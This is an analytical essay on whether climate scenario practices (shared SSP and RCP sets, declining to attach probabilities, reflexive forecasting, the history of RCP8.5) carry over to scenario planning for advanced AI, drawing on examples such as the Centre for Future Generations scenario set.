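# Where climate scenario methods do and do not carry over to advanced AI

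## How climate scenarios are made and what AI scenarios could borrow

Climate scenarios describe how population, the economy, energy use and greenhouse gas emissions could develop over the coming decades, usually to 2100. A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen or how probable it is. Nobody can forecast emissions in 2080 with any confidence, because they depend on future births, inventions, fuel prices and laws. Climate models need emissions figures to run, so scenarios supply them.

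The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has organised much of this work. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, counts four generations of scenario sets. An expert group drew up the first set, of four scenarios, in 1989. A set of six followed in 1992 and a set of forty in 2000. In 2006 the IPCC limited itself to a facilitating role and left scenario development to the wider research community, which produced the framework now in use.

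Analysts who study advanced AI (systems that could do much of the mental work people do now) have a similar problem. A government deciding on chip exports or safety rules today does not know what AI systems will be able to do in 2030. Some of these analysts have modeled their work on climate scenarios. Few people have written about whether this makes sense, so the case for or against it has to be inferred mostly by comparing what climate researchers and AI analysts do.

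### From a storyline to a climate model run

The current climate framework has two main parts, which different groups built separately. The Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) are scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions over time. Each is named for its radiative forcing in 2100, which is how much greenhouse gases and other drivers change the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre (W/m²). RCP2.6 is at the low end and RCP8.5, the much-disputed high-emissions scenario, is at the top. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are five storylines about population, economy and politics. Researchers combine the two in a grid, with storylines along one side and forcing levels along the other, and each cell they can fill is a scenario. *Health in the New Scenarios for Climate Change Research* adds climate policy as another building block, which moves a storyline from one forcing level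 to another.

The five storylines differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and to adapt to warming. Both are easy in SSP1 and hard in SSP3. In SSP4 cutting emissions is easy and adapting is hard, and SSP5 is the reverse. SSP2 lies in the middle and is a convenient example to follow through the whole chain, which *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas emissions implications* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail.

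To make one climate scenario, a large team of experts first wrote a short account of a world where social, economic and technological trends stay close to their historical course: incomes grow unevenly, institutions progress slowly, and population levels off after 2050. Smaller groups of five to ten experts then turned this account into tables of guidance for modellers on topics such as fuel resources, the pace of technological change and consumption habits.

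The next step is to project population, urbanisation and income, which drive the rest of the scenario. For SSP2, demographers projected a world population that peaks at 9.4 billion, with 80 per cent of people living in cities by the end of the century. Three teams of economists projected national incomes, and the organisers chose one team's figures for everyone to use.

Modellers feed these figures into an integrated assessment model, a computer model that links the economy to energy, land and climate. It calculates how much energy people would want, which fuels would meet the demand, and how forests and farmland would change. Modellers used six of these models. For each storyline, the organisers chose one model's result as the "marker", the version they recommend to other researchers. The SSP2 marker came from a model at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in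 Austria. In that run, without any new climate policy, energy demand roughly doubles by 2100, fossil fuels still dominate, and carbon dioxide emissions double. A simple climate model converts the emissions into forcing, which for SSP2 reaches about 6.5 W/m² in 2100.

Policy enters only at this point. Under SSP2's own assumption about climate politics, regions act separately at first and move to global cooperation between 2020 and 2040. Modellers add a carbon price, run the model, check the forcing, and adjust the price until the forcing meets a chosen target. In the marker model, bringing SSP2 down to 2.6 W/m² took an average price of about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide (discounted over the century). In other models with the same storyline and target, it took up to $110. The choice of model alone can therefore change the price elevenfold, so a modelling chain does not remove judgement from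 scenarios.

The last model in the chain is an Earth system model, a large simulation of atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. It projects rainfall, heat and sea ice region by region, which a global average cannot show. The shared forcing labels save a lot of work at this step. Climate modellers had already run RCP2.6, so a researcher who studies SSP2 at 2.6 W/m² can pair that storyline with the existing climate results instead of waiting for a new run. Riahi and colleagues describe the 2.6 target as broadly in line with holding warming to 2 °C.

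### Why the set is small and shared

Earth system models take a lot of computing to run, which limits the number of scenarios. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) includes only seven for CMIP7, the next coordinated round of climate model runs, because of the resources needed to set up, run and archive the simulations. It recommends ideally running each scenario at least five times, because the weather in a simulation varies by chance and a single run cannot separate that variation from the effect of the emissions. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2019) explained that the designers of the previous round kept their scenarios far enough apart for regional temperatures to differ by a statistically significant amount. A scenario halfway between two neighbours might take months of computing and produce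 results that can't be distinguished from theirs.

The seven CMIP7 scenarios fall into high, medium and low groups. In one of the two high scenarios, emissions stay high, and in the other, governments start making deep cuts in the second half of the century. One medium scenario extends current policies and the other tightens them after a delay. The three low scenarios differ in how far warming overshoots 1.5 °C and how soon it comes back down. Preliminary central estimates of warming in 2100 range from around 1.5 to almost 3.5 °C across the seven scenarios. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the association of integrated assessment modellers (IAMC), notes that warming could still exceed 4 °C because the climate's response is uncertain.

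Climate researchers have a separate reason to share scenarios, which is that sharing lets them combine and compare results. If one team studied floods under one emissions path and another studied harvests under a different one, nobody could add the results together. If two flood studies used different paths and disagreed, nobody could tell whether the difference came from their emissions assumptions or from how they modelled rivers. AI scenarios mostly lack the computing constraint, since a written narrative takes little besides its authors' time. An AI community could therefore have reason to share scenarios without having the climate modellers' reason to keep them so few.

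### Six practices

Six habits of the climate community look like candidates for borrowing.

1. A shared set. Many research teams use the same few scenarios, so that their results fit together.

2. No probabilities on scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to give any, on the ground that the calculation needs subjective choices on which researchers do not agree. They ask only that each scenario be plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood. That is already a rough statement of probability, and they go further when they say they expect readers to judge the scenarios at the edges less likely than those in the middle.

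3. Policy assumptions stated separately. The SSP storylines contain no new climate policy, so a researcher can hold the target fixed and change the world around it. With the target at 2.6 W/m², the marker models of Riahi and colleagues needed a carbon price of about $9 a tonne in SSP1 and $25 in SSP5, and from SSP3 no model could reach the target at all. The CMIP7 designers relax the practice somewhat: they still state the policy assumption openly, but they write it into the definition of each scenario. The High scenario, for instance, includes a rollback of existing climate policy.

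4. Common quantitative drivers. All six integrated assessment models started from the same population and income figures for each SSP. The RCPs had lacked this. Their organisers picked four scenarios from the published literature, as *Scenarios* recounts, and left the economic assumptions behind them unreconciled.

5. Periodic expert assessment. The IPCC reviews the scenario literature in each of its assessment cycles, and for the latest its working group on mitigation went through more than 2,000 global scenarios. New sets also get scrutiny before use. The CMIP7 proposal went to an advisory group of about 80 people in late 2023, to an open review in May 2024, and then through public review at the journal.

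6. Open data. Anyone can download the population, income, energy, land and emissions figures behind the SSPs from a database at IIASA. Openness about results has not settled complaints about the models themselves, which many outsiders (and, according to *Scenarios*, some modellers from rival groups) find hard to see into.

### What AI scenarios look like now

AI scenarios come in three main kinds. A dated narrative follows a single course of events month by month or year by year, as *AI 2027* does. A quantitative model, such as GATE, an economic model of AI built like a climate model, computes a path from equations and inputs that the user can change. The third kind, a set of contrasting futures, is the most similar to the SSPs.

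The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built such a set, *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, between August 2024 and April 2025. Its staff named the SSPs as one of the examples they followed, because the SSPs list the underlying drivers first and place a technical question within wider patterns of governance and inequality. They present their scenarios as aids to decision-making, not as predictions.

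The staff began with 25 parameters that could change a major decision about AI, then cut them to nine that were as causally independent of each other as possible. Each of the nine is a yes-or-no matter. Four concern the technology:

- whether AI agents can reliably carry out ordinary office tasks of more than five steps;
- whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold;
- whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse;
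- whether developers know a method that keeps systems to their developers' goals even when humans can no longer check the work.

The other five concern who leads and what the leaders do:

- whether the top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one;
- whether any single developer is at least a year ahead of the rest;
- whether a very large model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public;
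- whether the American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to outpace each other;
- whether at least 20 countries and regions, the United States, the European Union and China among them, have signed a binding agreement to restrict development.

Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations. The staff discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into roughly ten archetypes, with outside experts commenting along the way. They did this through discussion and ran no quantitative model, whereas the SSPs rely on six integrated assessment models.

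The staff dropped every combination in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They did so because they thought the misuse cases mattered more to policymakers, not because they thought this future unlikely. That is a defensible choice for a planning exercise, but it means the number of bad outcomes in the set is not evidence of how likely bad outcomes are. The staff also ruled out an American–Chinese race in a world without automated AI research, because they judged that governments would not care enough without it. That may well be right, but it is a claim about how two governments would behave, and the population tables used in climate scenarios do not have to include such claims.

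### Five claimed differences

The discarded race points to the most frequent objection to the whole comparison, that a few companies and governments decide much of what happens in AI. The main drivers of SSP2 are births, incomes and moves to the city, which result from billions of separate choices, so any one person's choice has a negligible effect. Five of the Centre's nine parameters depend on a handful of organisations. These organisations are strategic actors, meaning that the best choice for each depends on what it expects specific others to do. A company that would slow down if its rival did may speed up if it expects the rival to speed up, and a smooth trend line cannot represent that.

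AI progress may also be discontinuous, with a change much larger than the earlier trend would predict, whereas the SSP2 storyline describes a world in which trends mostly hold. The Centre's staff considered a parameter for a sudden take-off, in which a developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month. They left it out of the nine because they judged that it mainly raises the chance of misaligned systems, which another parameter already covers. Their yes-or-no scheme therefore varies whether automated research arrives, but covers much less about how abruptly it arrives.

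The people who make decisions about AI read AI scenarios and may act on them. This is an example of reflexivity, in which publishing a forecast or scenario changes what it describes. Climate scenarios can do this too. According to *Scenarios*, so many modelled pathways relied on technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air that those technologies came to seem unavoidable, although nobody had built them at scale. If AI scenarios differ, it is probably because fewer readers are needed to change the outcome. The head of an AI company can read a story about a race and order more chips the same week, whereas no single reader of SSP2 can shift world population.

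Those who hold the data on AI also have reasons to slant it. Developers test their own systems, and the results can influence investors, customers and regulators. The Centre's staff cited conflicting reports about AI capabilities as one reason for their project. Climate researchers can check at least some of their data without anyone's permission, because carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere and any laboratory with the right instrument can measure it.

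AI also changes much faster, and the Centre's staff had to revise their scenarios during the months it took to produce them. This speed may be a problem for climate scenarios too. According to a commentary in the journal *One Earth*, summarised by the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), AI could affect every driver in the SSPs and quickly make today's scenarios obsolete.

### How to test the analogy

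In an argument from analogy, we infer that a practice that worked in one field will work in another because the two are similar. The inference fails if the practice worked because of a feature the second field lacks, so general similarities and differences between climate and AI don't settle whether a method carries over. Both are global, uncertain and politically charged, but that doesn't show whether a ten-year-old population table would have an AI equivalent. AI changes faster than the climate, which doesn't make a public database less useful as long as somebody keeps it up to date.

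A claimed difference between climate and AI is a reason to drop a climate practice if it meets three conditions. The difference must appear in actual cases from both fields, not just in simplified accounts of them. The practice must depend on the feature that AI lacks. And there must be no way to amend the practice so that it no longer depends on that feature.

Climate researchers can give every team the same population and income figures as drivers because they assume that these lead to emissions and then warming, but that warming does not change the drivers. AI looks different because more capable systems may speed up the research that produces the next ones. The Centre counts this feedback loop among the features that set AI apart.

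As AI could, warming feeds back on the economy that drives it, for example through harvests, but climate modellers deliberately leave this feedback out of their scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues explain that researchers who study impacts will add the damage later, and would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. They concede that the omission matters most in the high scenarios, where the damage would be greatest. Leaving the feedback out works only if it is slow or weak enough to ignore for a while. An AI research loop that closed within a year or two would be too fast to ignore, so a fixed table of research spending and staff to 2040 could be wrong almost as soon as the loop began.

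The method still seems adaptable. Van Vuuren and colleagues already encourage modellers to build extra scenarios that include climate damage, because users want them. AI modellers could do something similar from the outset by agreeing on starting values and on a rule for how capability changes the pace of research, then letting each model compute the path. Scenarios would be somewhat harder to compare, because two teams could end up with different drivers as well as different results. The teams would also have to agree on the rule, which is the part of the problem that AI researchers understand least.

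## The dispute over giving the 2000 emissions scenarios probabilities

The IPCC published forty emissions scenarios in 2000 without giving any of them a probability, and the following year climate researchers began to argue about whether it should have. Much of the argument was about ignorance, since nobody knows what the world economy will look like in 2090. Some of it was about reflexivity, because emissions depend on people's decisions and climate projections may influence those decisions. Climate researchers were writing about this difficulty by 2004, and AI forecasters now have it with their own readers.

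### Warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C

The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* presented the forty scenarios, which its team built using six computer models and a wide range of assumptions about what drives emissions. According to *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004), the team held that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the scenarios, and that the full range best described the uncertainty.

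The IPCC then used the scenarios in its Third Assessment Report of 2001, which projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C over the century. The top of its earlier range had been 3.5 °C, so the new upper limit attracted a lot of attention. But the IPCC had no way to tell readers even roughly how likely 5.8 °C was.

Such a range reflects uncertainty about how much greenhouse gas people will emit and how strongly the climate will respond. Researchers measure the response by climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, which the IPCC had long put at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Data on past temperatures can narrow the estimate of climate sensitivity, but there are no data on emissions in 2090. Most of the dispute was about whether experts should assign probabilities to future emissions anyway.

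Experts had at least some basis for giving the scenarios probabilities. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), which includes a short history of the dispute, notes that some routes to high emissions, such as fast growth in both population and income per person, look less likely than others. If experts can judge relative likelihood, it is fair to ask why they can't be a little more precise.

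### The case for probabilities

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in *Nature* in May 2001, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued that a response to global warming has to start with an assessment of how likely it is. He and a team led by John Reilly also warned that if readers were given a range of scenarios without probabilities, some would pick one arbitrarily and others would treat them all as equally likely.

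The second mistake, giving every scenario the same weight, is easy to make and can be serious. Modellers might write ten variants of a story about rapid growth and two about slow growth because rapid growth interests them more. A reader who weights every scenario equally will then conclude that rapid growth is five times as likely, although nobody made that judgement.

Schneider's side could therefore accept that any probability for future emissions would be subjective. Readers have to make some assumption about the odds before deciding how high to build a sea wall, and experts are probably better placed to make it. The IPCC's 2007 volume on impacts reports the argument that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers will do it themselves, without the established techniques for controlling known biases.

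Two teams estimated probabilities anyway. Reilly and his co-authors put the 90 per cent confidence limits for warming at 1.1 and 4.5 °C. Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper, using different methods, got 1.7 to 4.9 °C for the period from 1990 to 2100. The upper limits are 1.3 and 0.9 °C below the IPCC's 5.8 °C, which suggests that warming near the top of the IPCC's range was very unlikely. The lower limits agree less well, with one below the IPCC's 1.4 °C and the other above it. If sound, either estimate gave readers a better idea of what to prepare for than the IPCC's range alone, but nobody will be able to check the estimates until 2100.

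### The case against

Arnulf Grubler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic replied to Schneider in *Nature* two months later. Nakicenovic was the first-named author of the 2000 scenario report. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they urged researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely.

Grubler and co-authors, and Myles Allen and co-authors, made the fuller case in two other papers. According to the IPCC, they wrote that the lead authors had unanimously agreed that no method of assigning probabilities to a hundred-year climate forecast was widely enough accepted, or well enough documented, to pass the review process. They said the task was hard because it is very difficult to assign reliable odds to social and economic trends after 2050, because experts could not agree on a range for quantities such as climate sensitivity, and because the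 climate might respond abruptly instead of in proportion to emissions.

This claim is narrow, because a method that could not pass review in 2001 might pass in 2010. The second reason had weakened somewhat by 2007, when a growing number of researchers were publishing probability distributions for climate sensitivity. The first reason has lasted better, and the designers of the CMIP7 scenarios still decline to give probabilities on similar grounds.

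Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, took a position between the two camps. They pointed out that a single scenario, taken literally, has practically no chance of coming true. SSP2, for example, includes figures for population, income and energy use in every decade, and the world will not match all of them. But a scenario can also stand for a cluster of similar futures, and people can reasonably judge one cluster more likely than another. On this view, they still cannot derive an objective probability distribution from a set of scenarios, because the scenario developers did not draw the set as a random sample of futures.

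Dessai and Hulme thought it was still unclear whether probabilities help people adapt to climate change. In their view, the answer depended on the purpose, the timescale and even the analyst's training. Some later research is consistent with this. In a study of low flows in the Thames basin, Wilby and Harris found that differences between climate models were the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of the choice of emissions scenario. A water manager with that problem would gain little from better estimates of how likely each emissions scenario is.

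### Decisions without agreed odds

Lempert, Nakicenovic and their co-authors asked whether policymakers needed probabilities at all. They described climate change as a case of deep uncertainty, in which decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities to put into it, or the values by which to rank the outcomes.

In the usual method, which Lempert and colleagues call "predict-then-act", an analyst works out how likely each future is, calculates the expected benefit of each policy, and recommends the best one. If the probabilities are poor, the recommendation may be too. Lempert and colleagues also worried that decision-makers tend to find expert probabilities most credible when they already fit the decision-makers' own values and priorities.

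Their alternative starts with the policy. An analyst runs a model thousands of times with different assumptions, then sorts the runs by whether the policy does well or badly. The analyst looks for what the bad runs have in common and for a cheap way to guard against it. The analyst considers probabilities at the end, by asking how likely the bad cases would have to be for a different policy to be better.

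Lempert and Schlesinger had used this approach to compare strategies for cutting emissions. They found that the choice of strategy depended mainly on the chance of severe climate damage and the chance of a highly variable climate, and very little on the other uncertainties they looked at. People who disagreed about dozens of other quantities could therefore choose a strategy without resolving most of those disagreements.

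This seems the most useful idea to come out of the dispute, although its proponents admit that it still requires judgement, since someone has to choose the models, the range of assumptions and the list of policies. They also concede that predict-then-act needs less computing and is probably more useful where scientists can set firm boundaries on the problem.

### Human reflexive uncertainty

The objections to probabilities so far are mostly about missing knowledge. Some climate researchers thought human behaviour raised a separate problem, and they divided uncertainty into three kinds to explain it.

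Epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge of how a system works. An example is climate sensitivity, which researchers can estimate with data, repeated model runs and expert judgement. Natural stochastic uncertainty comes from the chaotic behaviour of the climate. Modellers can measure it, within limits, by running the same model many times from slightly different starting points. Human reflexive uncertainty exists because people are part of the system that researchers are trying to predict. They cause the emissions, and they can cut them or adapt to their effects once they learn what to expect.

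Those who used the term thought that nobody could meaningfully quantify this last kind, so analysts had to use scenarios for it. Dessai and Hulme likewise called reflexive human behaviour "largely intractable in the context of prediction". If the IPCC had announced a 60 per cent chance of 5 °C of warming, some governments might have taxed carbon in response, and the chance would have fallen. To get the number right, the IPCC would have had to account for how people reacted to it. Scenarios avoid this problem because analysts don't claim that they will happen, so a scenario of a very hot future isn't wrong if governments read it and prevent that future.

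The first of two problems with this argument is that people also respond to scenarios without probabilities, as they did to the pathways that relied on carbon removal. An author who leaves out the probability can't be shown to have made a false forecast, but may influence events just as much.

Second, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. Economists had worked out fifty years earlier that a forecast can change what people do and still be correct, if the forecaster allows for the change.

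### When a published forecast can still be right

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible using economic theory and statistics, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so change the outcome. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give traffic as a modern example. If an app shows a road as clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up.

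Two papers from 1954 answered Morgenstern. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private forecast, which the forecaster keeps secret, from a public one, which people can act on, and asked whether a public forecast could come true even after people had reacted to it.

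For example, suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some of her supporters stay at home if they think she will win easily, so she loses a quarter of a point for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50. If a pollster publishes 60, she gets 57.5 and the forecast is wrong. If the pollster publishes 58, she loses two points and gets 58, so the correct public forecast is 58 even though the correct private forecast is 60.

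Let *p* be the published forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *R(p)* be the outcome after people react to it. A public forecast is correct if *R(p) = p*. The general result requires only that the outcome also lie between 0 and 1 and that *R* be continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

Some forecast must equal its outcome if the gap between them, *R(p) − p*, changes continuously as the forecast goes from 0 to 1. When the forecast is 0, the gap can't be negative, because the outcome can't be below 0. When the forecast is 1, the gap can't be positive, because the outcome can't be above 1. The gap must therefore be zero somewhere in that range. Simon made the same point with a drawing of a square, with forecasts along the bottom, outcomes up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Any unbroken line inside the square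 from its left side to its right must touch that diagonal.

The outcome can be a vote share, a price or, as in the climate dispute, the chance that something happens. So reflexivity alone doesn't make probabilities impossible. From their result, Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social forecasting was making a good private forecast.

That was too optimistic, because they had proved that a correct forecast exists but had not shown how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that the forecaster has to know the whole response, including how many people will believe the forecast. In the election example, if only half of those supporters believe the pollster, the effect halves and the correct forecast rises from 58 to about 59. A one-point error hardly matters in an election, but to forecast emissions in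 2090, the IPCC would have had to know how governments that do not exist yet would react to decades of its own reports. The proponents of human reflexive uncertainty may have been right to avoid probabilities, but the better reason for avoiding them was that nobody knew how governments would respond to the forecasts.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in a model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

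### When no published forecast is right

The 1954 result also depends on continuity, and some critics doubt that people's behavior is continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites one of them, Henshel, who thinks the result rarely applies to real societies.

An invented case shows what can go wrong. A government will step in to prevent a disaster if the published chance of it is 50 per cent or more. The true chance is 30 per cent if the government steps in and 70 per cent if it doesn't.

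If a government acts on any forecast that puts the chance of a disaster at 50 per cent or more, and acting lowers that chance from 70 per cent to 30, no published forecast can be correct. A forecast of 50 or more is too high, because the government acts and the true chance is 30, while a lower forecast reassures the government and is too low, because the chance stays at 70. This holds even if the forecaster knows everything about the disaster and the government. The best available forecast is 50 per cent, or just below it, which is wrong by about 20 points.

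Rules like the government's are common. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) mentions that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cut-off. He proves that a forecaster can, in a sense, get around the problem by choosing the forecast at random. In the disaster example, the forecaster could publish 50 per cent about half the time and 49 per cent the other half. The disaster would then happen in about half of many such cases, so the forecasts would match the outcomes on average.

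But the government would learn almost nothing from this, because it would always read a number close to 50 when the true chance was either 30 or 70. Perdomo makes the same criticism of his own solution and shows that random forecasts can match outcomes on average and still explain none of the variation in them. His method for finding the right mixture also requires publishing forecasts many times and observing what happens after each one. That could work for students or traffic, but not for a forecast of the twenty-first century, which can't be repeated.

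### Why the number of decision-makers matters

The disaster case goes wrong because a single actor has a large effect and one sharp trigger. Suppose instead that a thousand local authorities share the job. Each can lower the chance of disaster by 0.04 percentage points, so together they can bring it from 70 to 30 per cent. Their triggers are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, so some act at the first hint of danger and others wait until they are nearly certain.

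If the forecaster now publishes 50 per cent, half of the authorities act and lower the chance from 70 to 50 per cent, so the forecast is correct. Each authority still acts abruptly at its own threshold, but none changes the chance by more than 0.04 points, so the overall response is close to a smooth line. Palacio-Vera models a population rather like this, in which each person has a negligible effect and a personal tipping point.

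The variety of the authorities' triggers matters as much as the number of authorities. If all thousand copied the same 50 per cent trigger from a national handbook, they would act together, and the forecaster would face the original problem again. People can also act together because they watch one another. Palacio-Vera calls those who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and gives bank runs as an example. Each depositor has a tiny effect, but a widely believed forecast of a run can cause one.

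A bank run differs from the disaster case because a forecast of failure makes failure more likely. Suppose that a bank has an 80 per cent chance of failing if an analyst publishes a figure of 50 per cent or more, and a 20 per cent chance otherwise. The analyst can easily find a correct forecast, since either 80 or 20 per cent would be correct once published, but choosing between them also determines the bank's chance of failing.

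Greenhouse gas emissions are probably closer to the case of the thousand authorities than to that of the single government, because billions of people and many governments affect them, over decades and with different priorities. Although a few large countries account for much of the total and governments sometimes adopt shared targets, a new climate projection is unlikely to cause a large, sudden change in world emissions. For the IPCC, the possibility that no correct forecast existed was therefore probably a smaller problem than the difficulty of finding one.

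### Whether AI forecasts should carry probabilities

This could mean that AI forecasters have more reason than the IPCC to leave out probabilities. With so few decision-makers, the response to a forecast may be abrupt. If a respected group published a 60 per cent chance that AI systems would take over most AI research within two years, a government might restrict the largest training runs, which could make the forecast fail. Or rival companies might speed up, which could make it come true. It would be hard to predict which reaction would have the larger effect, because the forecaster can't average over thousands of decision-makers and may have to guess what three or four people will do.

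If a forecast helped to start an AI race and then came true, that would be poor evidence that the forecaster understood AI, just as an analyst whose prediction of a bank's failure sets off a run on it hasn't shown much insight into banks.

Most of the objections in 2001 were about a period of a hundred years, and the opposite answer starts from there. *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections*, by Katzav, Thompson and colleagues, still advises against probability distributions for future climate, partly because of the lack of opportunities to test them. The paper contrasts this with weather forecasting, where forecasters find out within days whether they were right.

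Many AI questions are closer to weather forecasts in this respect. Anyone can check next year whether a system reached a given test score by December, and *AI 2027* gives dates for its events. A forecaster who answers a hundred such questions can check whether the events given a 70 per cent chance happened about 70 per cent of the time. By forecasting repeatedly, the forecaster can also learn how readers react. Readers also have less time to affect the result when the date is near.

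This answer is convincing for questions that no major decision-maker will act on, such as next year's test scores, but weaker for the questions policymakers care about most. A good record on test scores doesn't show that a forecaster can predict how a government will respond to a warning, and forecasters can't build a record on one-time events such as the first full automation of AI research.

Scoring can also reward the wrong behaviour. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. When a forecast doesn't affect the outcome, forecasters get their best expected score by publishing what they believe. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, is about forecasts that do affect the outcome.

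In a hypothetical case, a technology's chance of arriving on time depends on investment, and investors read the forecast. The chance is 30 per cent plus six-tenths of whatever probability the forecaster publishes. The correct public forecast is 75 per cent, since 30 plus 45 is 75, and its expected Brier score is about 0.19. If the forecaster publishes 100 per cent instead, the true chance rises to 90 per cent. The forecast is now ten points too high, but its expected score improves to 0.10. As a commenter on the post explains, a forecaster can gain by being more accurate or by making the outcome more predictable, as the exaggeration does here.

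On balance, the climate dispute doesn't support a general rule against probabilities in AI forecasting. The IPCC left them out mainly because the scenarios covered such a long period and there was no accepted method for assigning them. Both reasons are weaker for a question about next year. The concern that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts does apply to AI, probably more strongly than it did to emissions, but only for forecasts that could change what a powerful reader does.

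The climate literature contains a partial remedy for those forecasts. Dessai and Hulme saw considerable scope for combining scenarios with conditional probabilities, which hold only if a stated condition is met. In the disaster example, the forecaster could publish a probability of 70 per cent if the government does nothing and 30 per cent if it steps in. Both figures are correct whatever the government decides, and they are more useful than a single number because they show the government what its own action would achieve. Climate researchers do something similar when they state policy assumptions separately from the rest of a scenario.

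An AI forecaster could give one probability of a serious accident if governments require outside testing and another if they don't. This works only if the condition covers the main ways readers might respond. If companies also change their plans after they see the forecast, both probabilities may be wrong. Each added condition doubles the number of cases to estimate, and only one case will happen, so the forecaster can't test the others directly.

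Policymakers can sometimes choose a policy without a single published probability that everyone accepts. Suppose that a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent an accident that causes $20 billion of damage. On expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the chance of the accident is above 5 per cent. An expert who puts the chance at 10 per cent and another who puts it at 60 per cent disagree a great deal about AI, but both should recommend the safeguard. This is a simple version of the method of Lempert and colleagues. If one expert put the chance at 2 per cent, the two would still have to argue about the odds.

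## The high-emissions scenario RCP8.5, from 2011 to its retirement in 2026

In 2001 Schneider and others warned that if experts published scenarios without probabilities, readers would assign their own. Something like this happened to RCP8.5, the highest of the four emissions scenarios that climate researchers published in 2011. Its makers gave it no probability, but many researchers came to treat it as what would happen without climate policy. In April 2026 the CMIP7 scenario designers judged emissions that high implausible and left them out of the new set. People now disagree about whether the world turned away from RCP8.5 or was never heading there.

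### A world that runs on coal

Researchers at IIASA, the Austrian institute that also produced the SSP2 marker, built RCP8.5 by updating a storyline from the IPCC's 2000 report. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a divided world in which countries trade little energy or technology and rely on their own fuel. Population reaches 12 billion by 2100, average income is only about $20,000 a head (in 2005 dollars), and no government has a climate policy.

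In RCP8.5, energy demand almost triples, partly because efficiency improves slowly. The energy needed per dollar of output falls by 0.5 per cent a year, half the average rate between 1940 and 2000. Over a hundred years, it falls by about 39 per cent, compared with 63 per cent at the earlier rate. Renewables also improve slowly, with costs falling by less than 10 per cent each time capacity doubles, so fossil fuels stay cheaper. When easily reached oil runs short, companies turn coal into liquid fuel.

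In RCP8.5, yearly carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple by 2100. Riahi and colleagues wrote in 2011 that coal use rises almost tenfold, but Hausfather, Peters and Forster give a fivefold increase in *On the death of RCP8.5*, published in May 2026. Different starting years may explain part of the gap. Coal use grew by nearly half in the decade before 2011, so a tenfold rise since 2000 would be less than a sevenfold rise since 2010.

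*The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) reports that the organisers of the RCPs reviewed 324 published scenarios to choose their four, and 37 met their criteria. About nine in ten of the published baselines, which are scenarios without climate policy, ended with lower forcing than RCP8.5. Most baselines had emissions in 2100 close to those of RCP6, the next scenario down.

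This percentile depends on which scenarios modellers chose to publish. Those scenarios are not a random sample of possible futures, as Dessai and Hulme had pointed out about an earlier set, so the percentile doesn't mean that RCP8.5 had a 10 per cent chance of coming true.

### How it became "business as usual"

Some of the confusion began with the scenario's makers, who called it a "relatively conservative business as usual case". They seem to have meant that they made cautious assumptions about technical progress and left out climate policy, but a reader could easily think the phrase described the path the world was on.

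The choice of scenarios probably also encouraged researchers to use RCP8.5 as the no-policy case when they compared worlds with and without climate policy. The organisers wanted an even number of scenarios so that there would be no clear middle one. They described RCP2.6 as a scenario of strong emissions cuts, RCP4.5 and RCP6 as scenarios in which forcing stabilises, and only RCP8.5 as a baseline, although they added that RCP6 could also serve as a medium baseline.

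Carbon Brief's 2019 explainer, *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, quotes a warning from Richard Moss and colleagues, who set out the plan for the RCPs. They wrote that RCP8.5 could not be the no-policy reference for the other three, because each scenario had its own assumptions about the economy and technology. If a study found less flooding under RCP2.6 than under RCP8.5, some of the difference might come from RCP8.5's 12 billion people and slow innovation rather than from climate policy. The SSPs were supposed to solve this with shared storylines, but they took much longer than planned and weren't ready for the IPCC's 2013 report.

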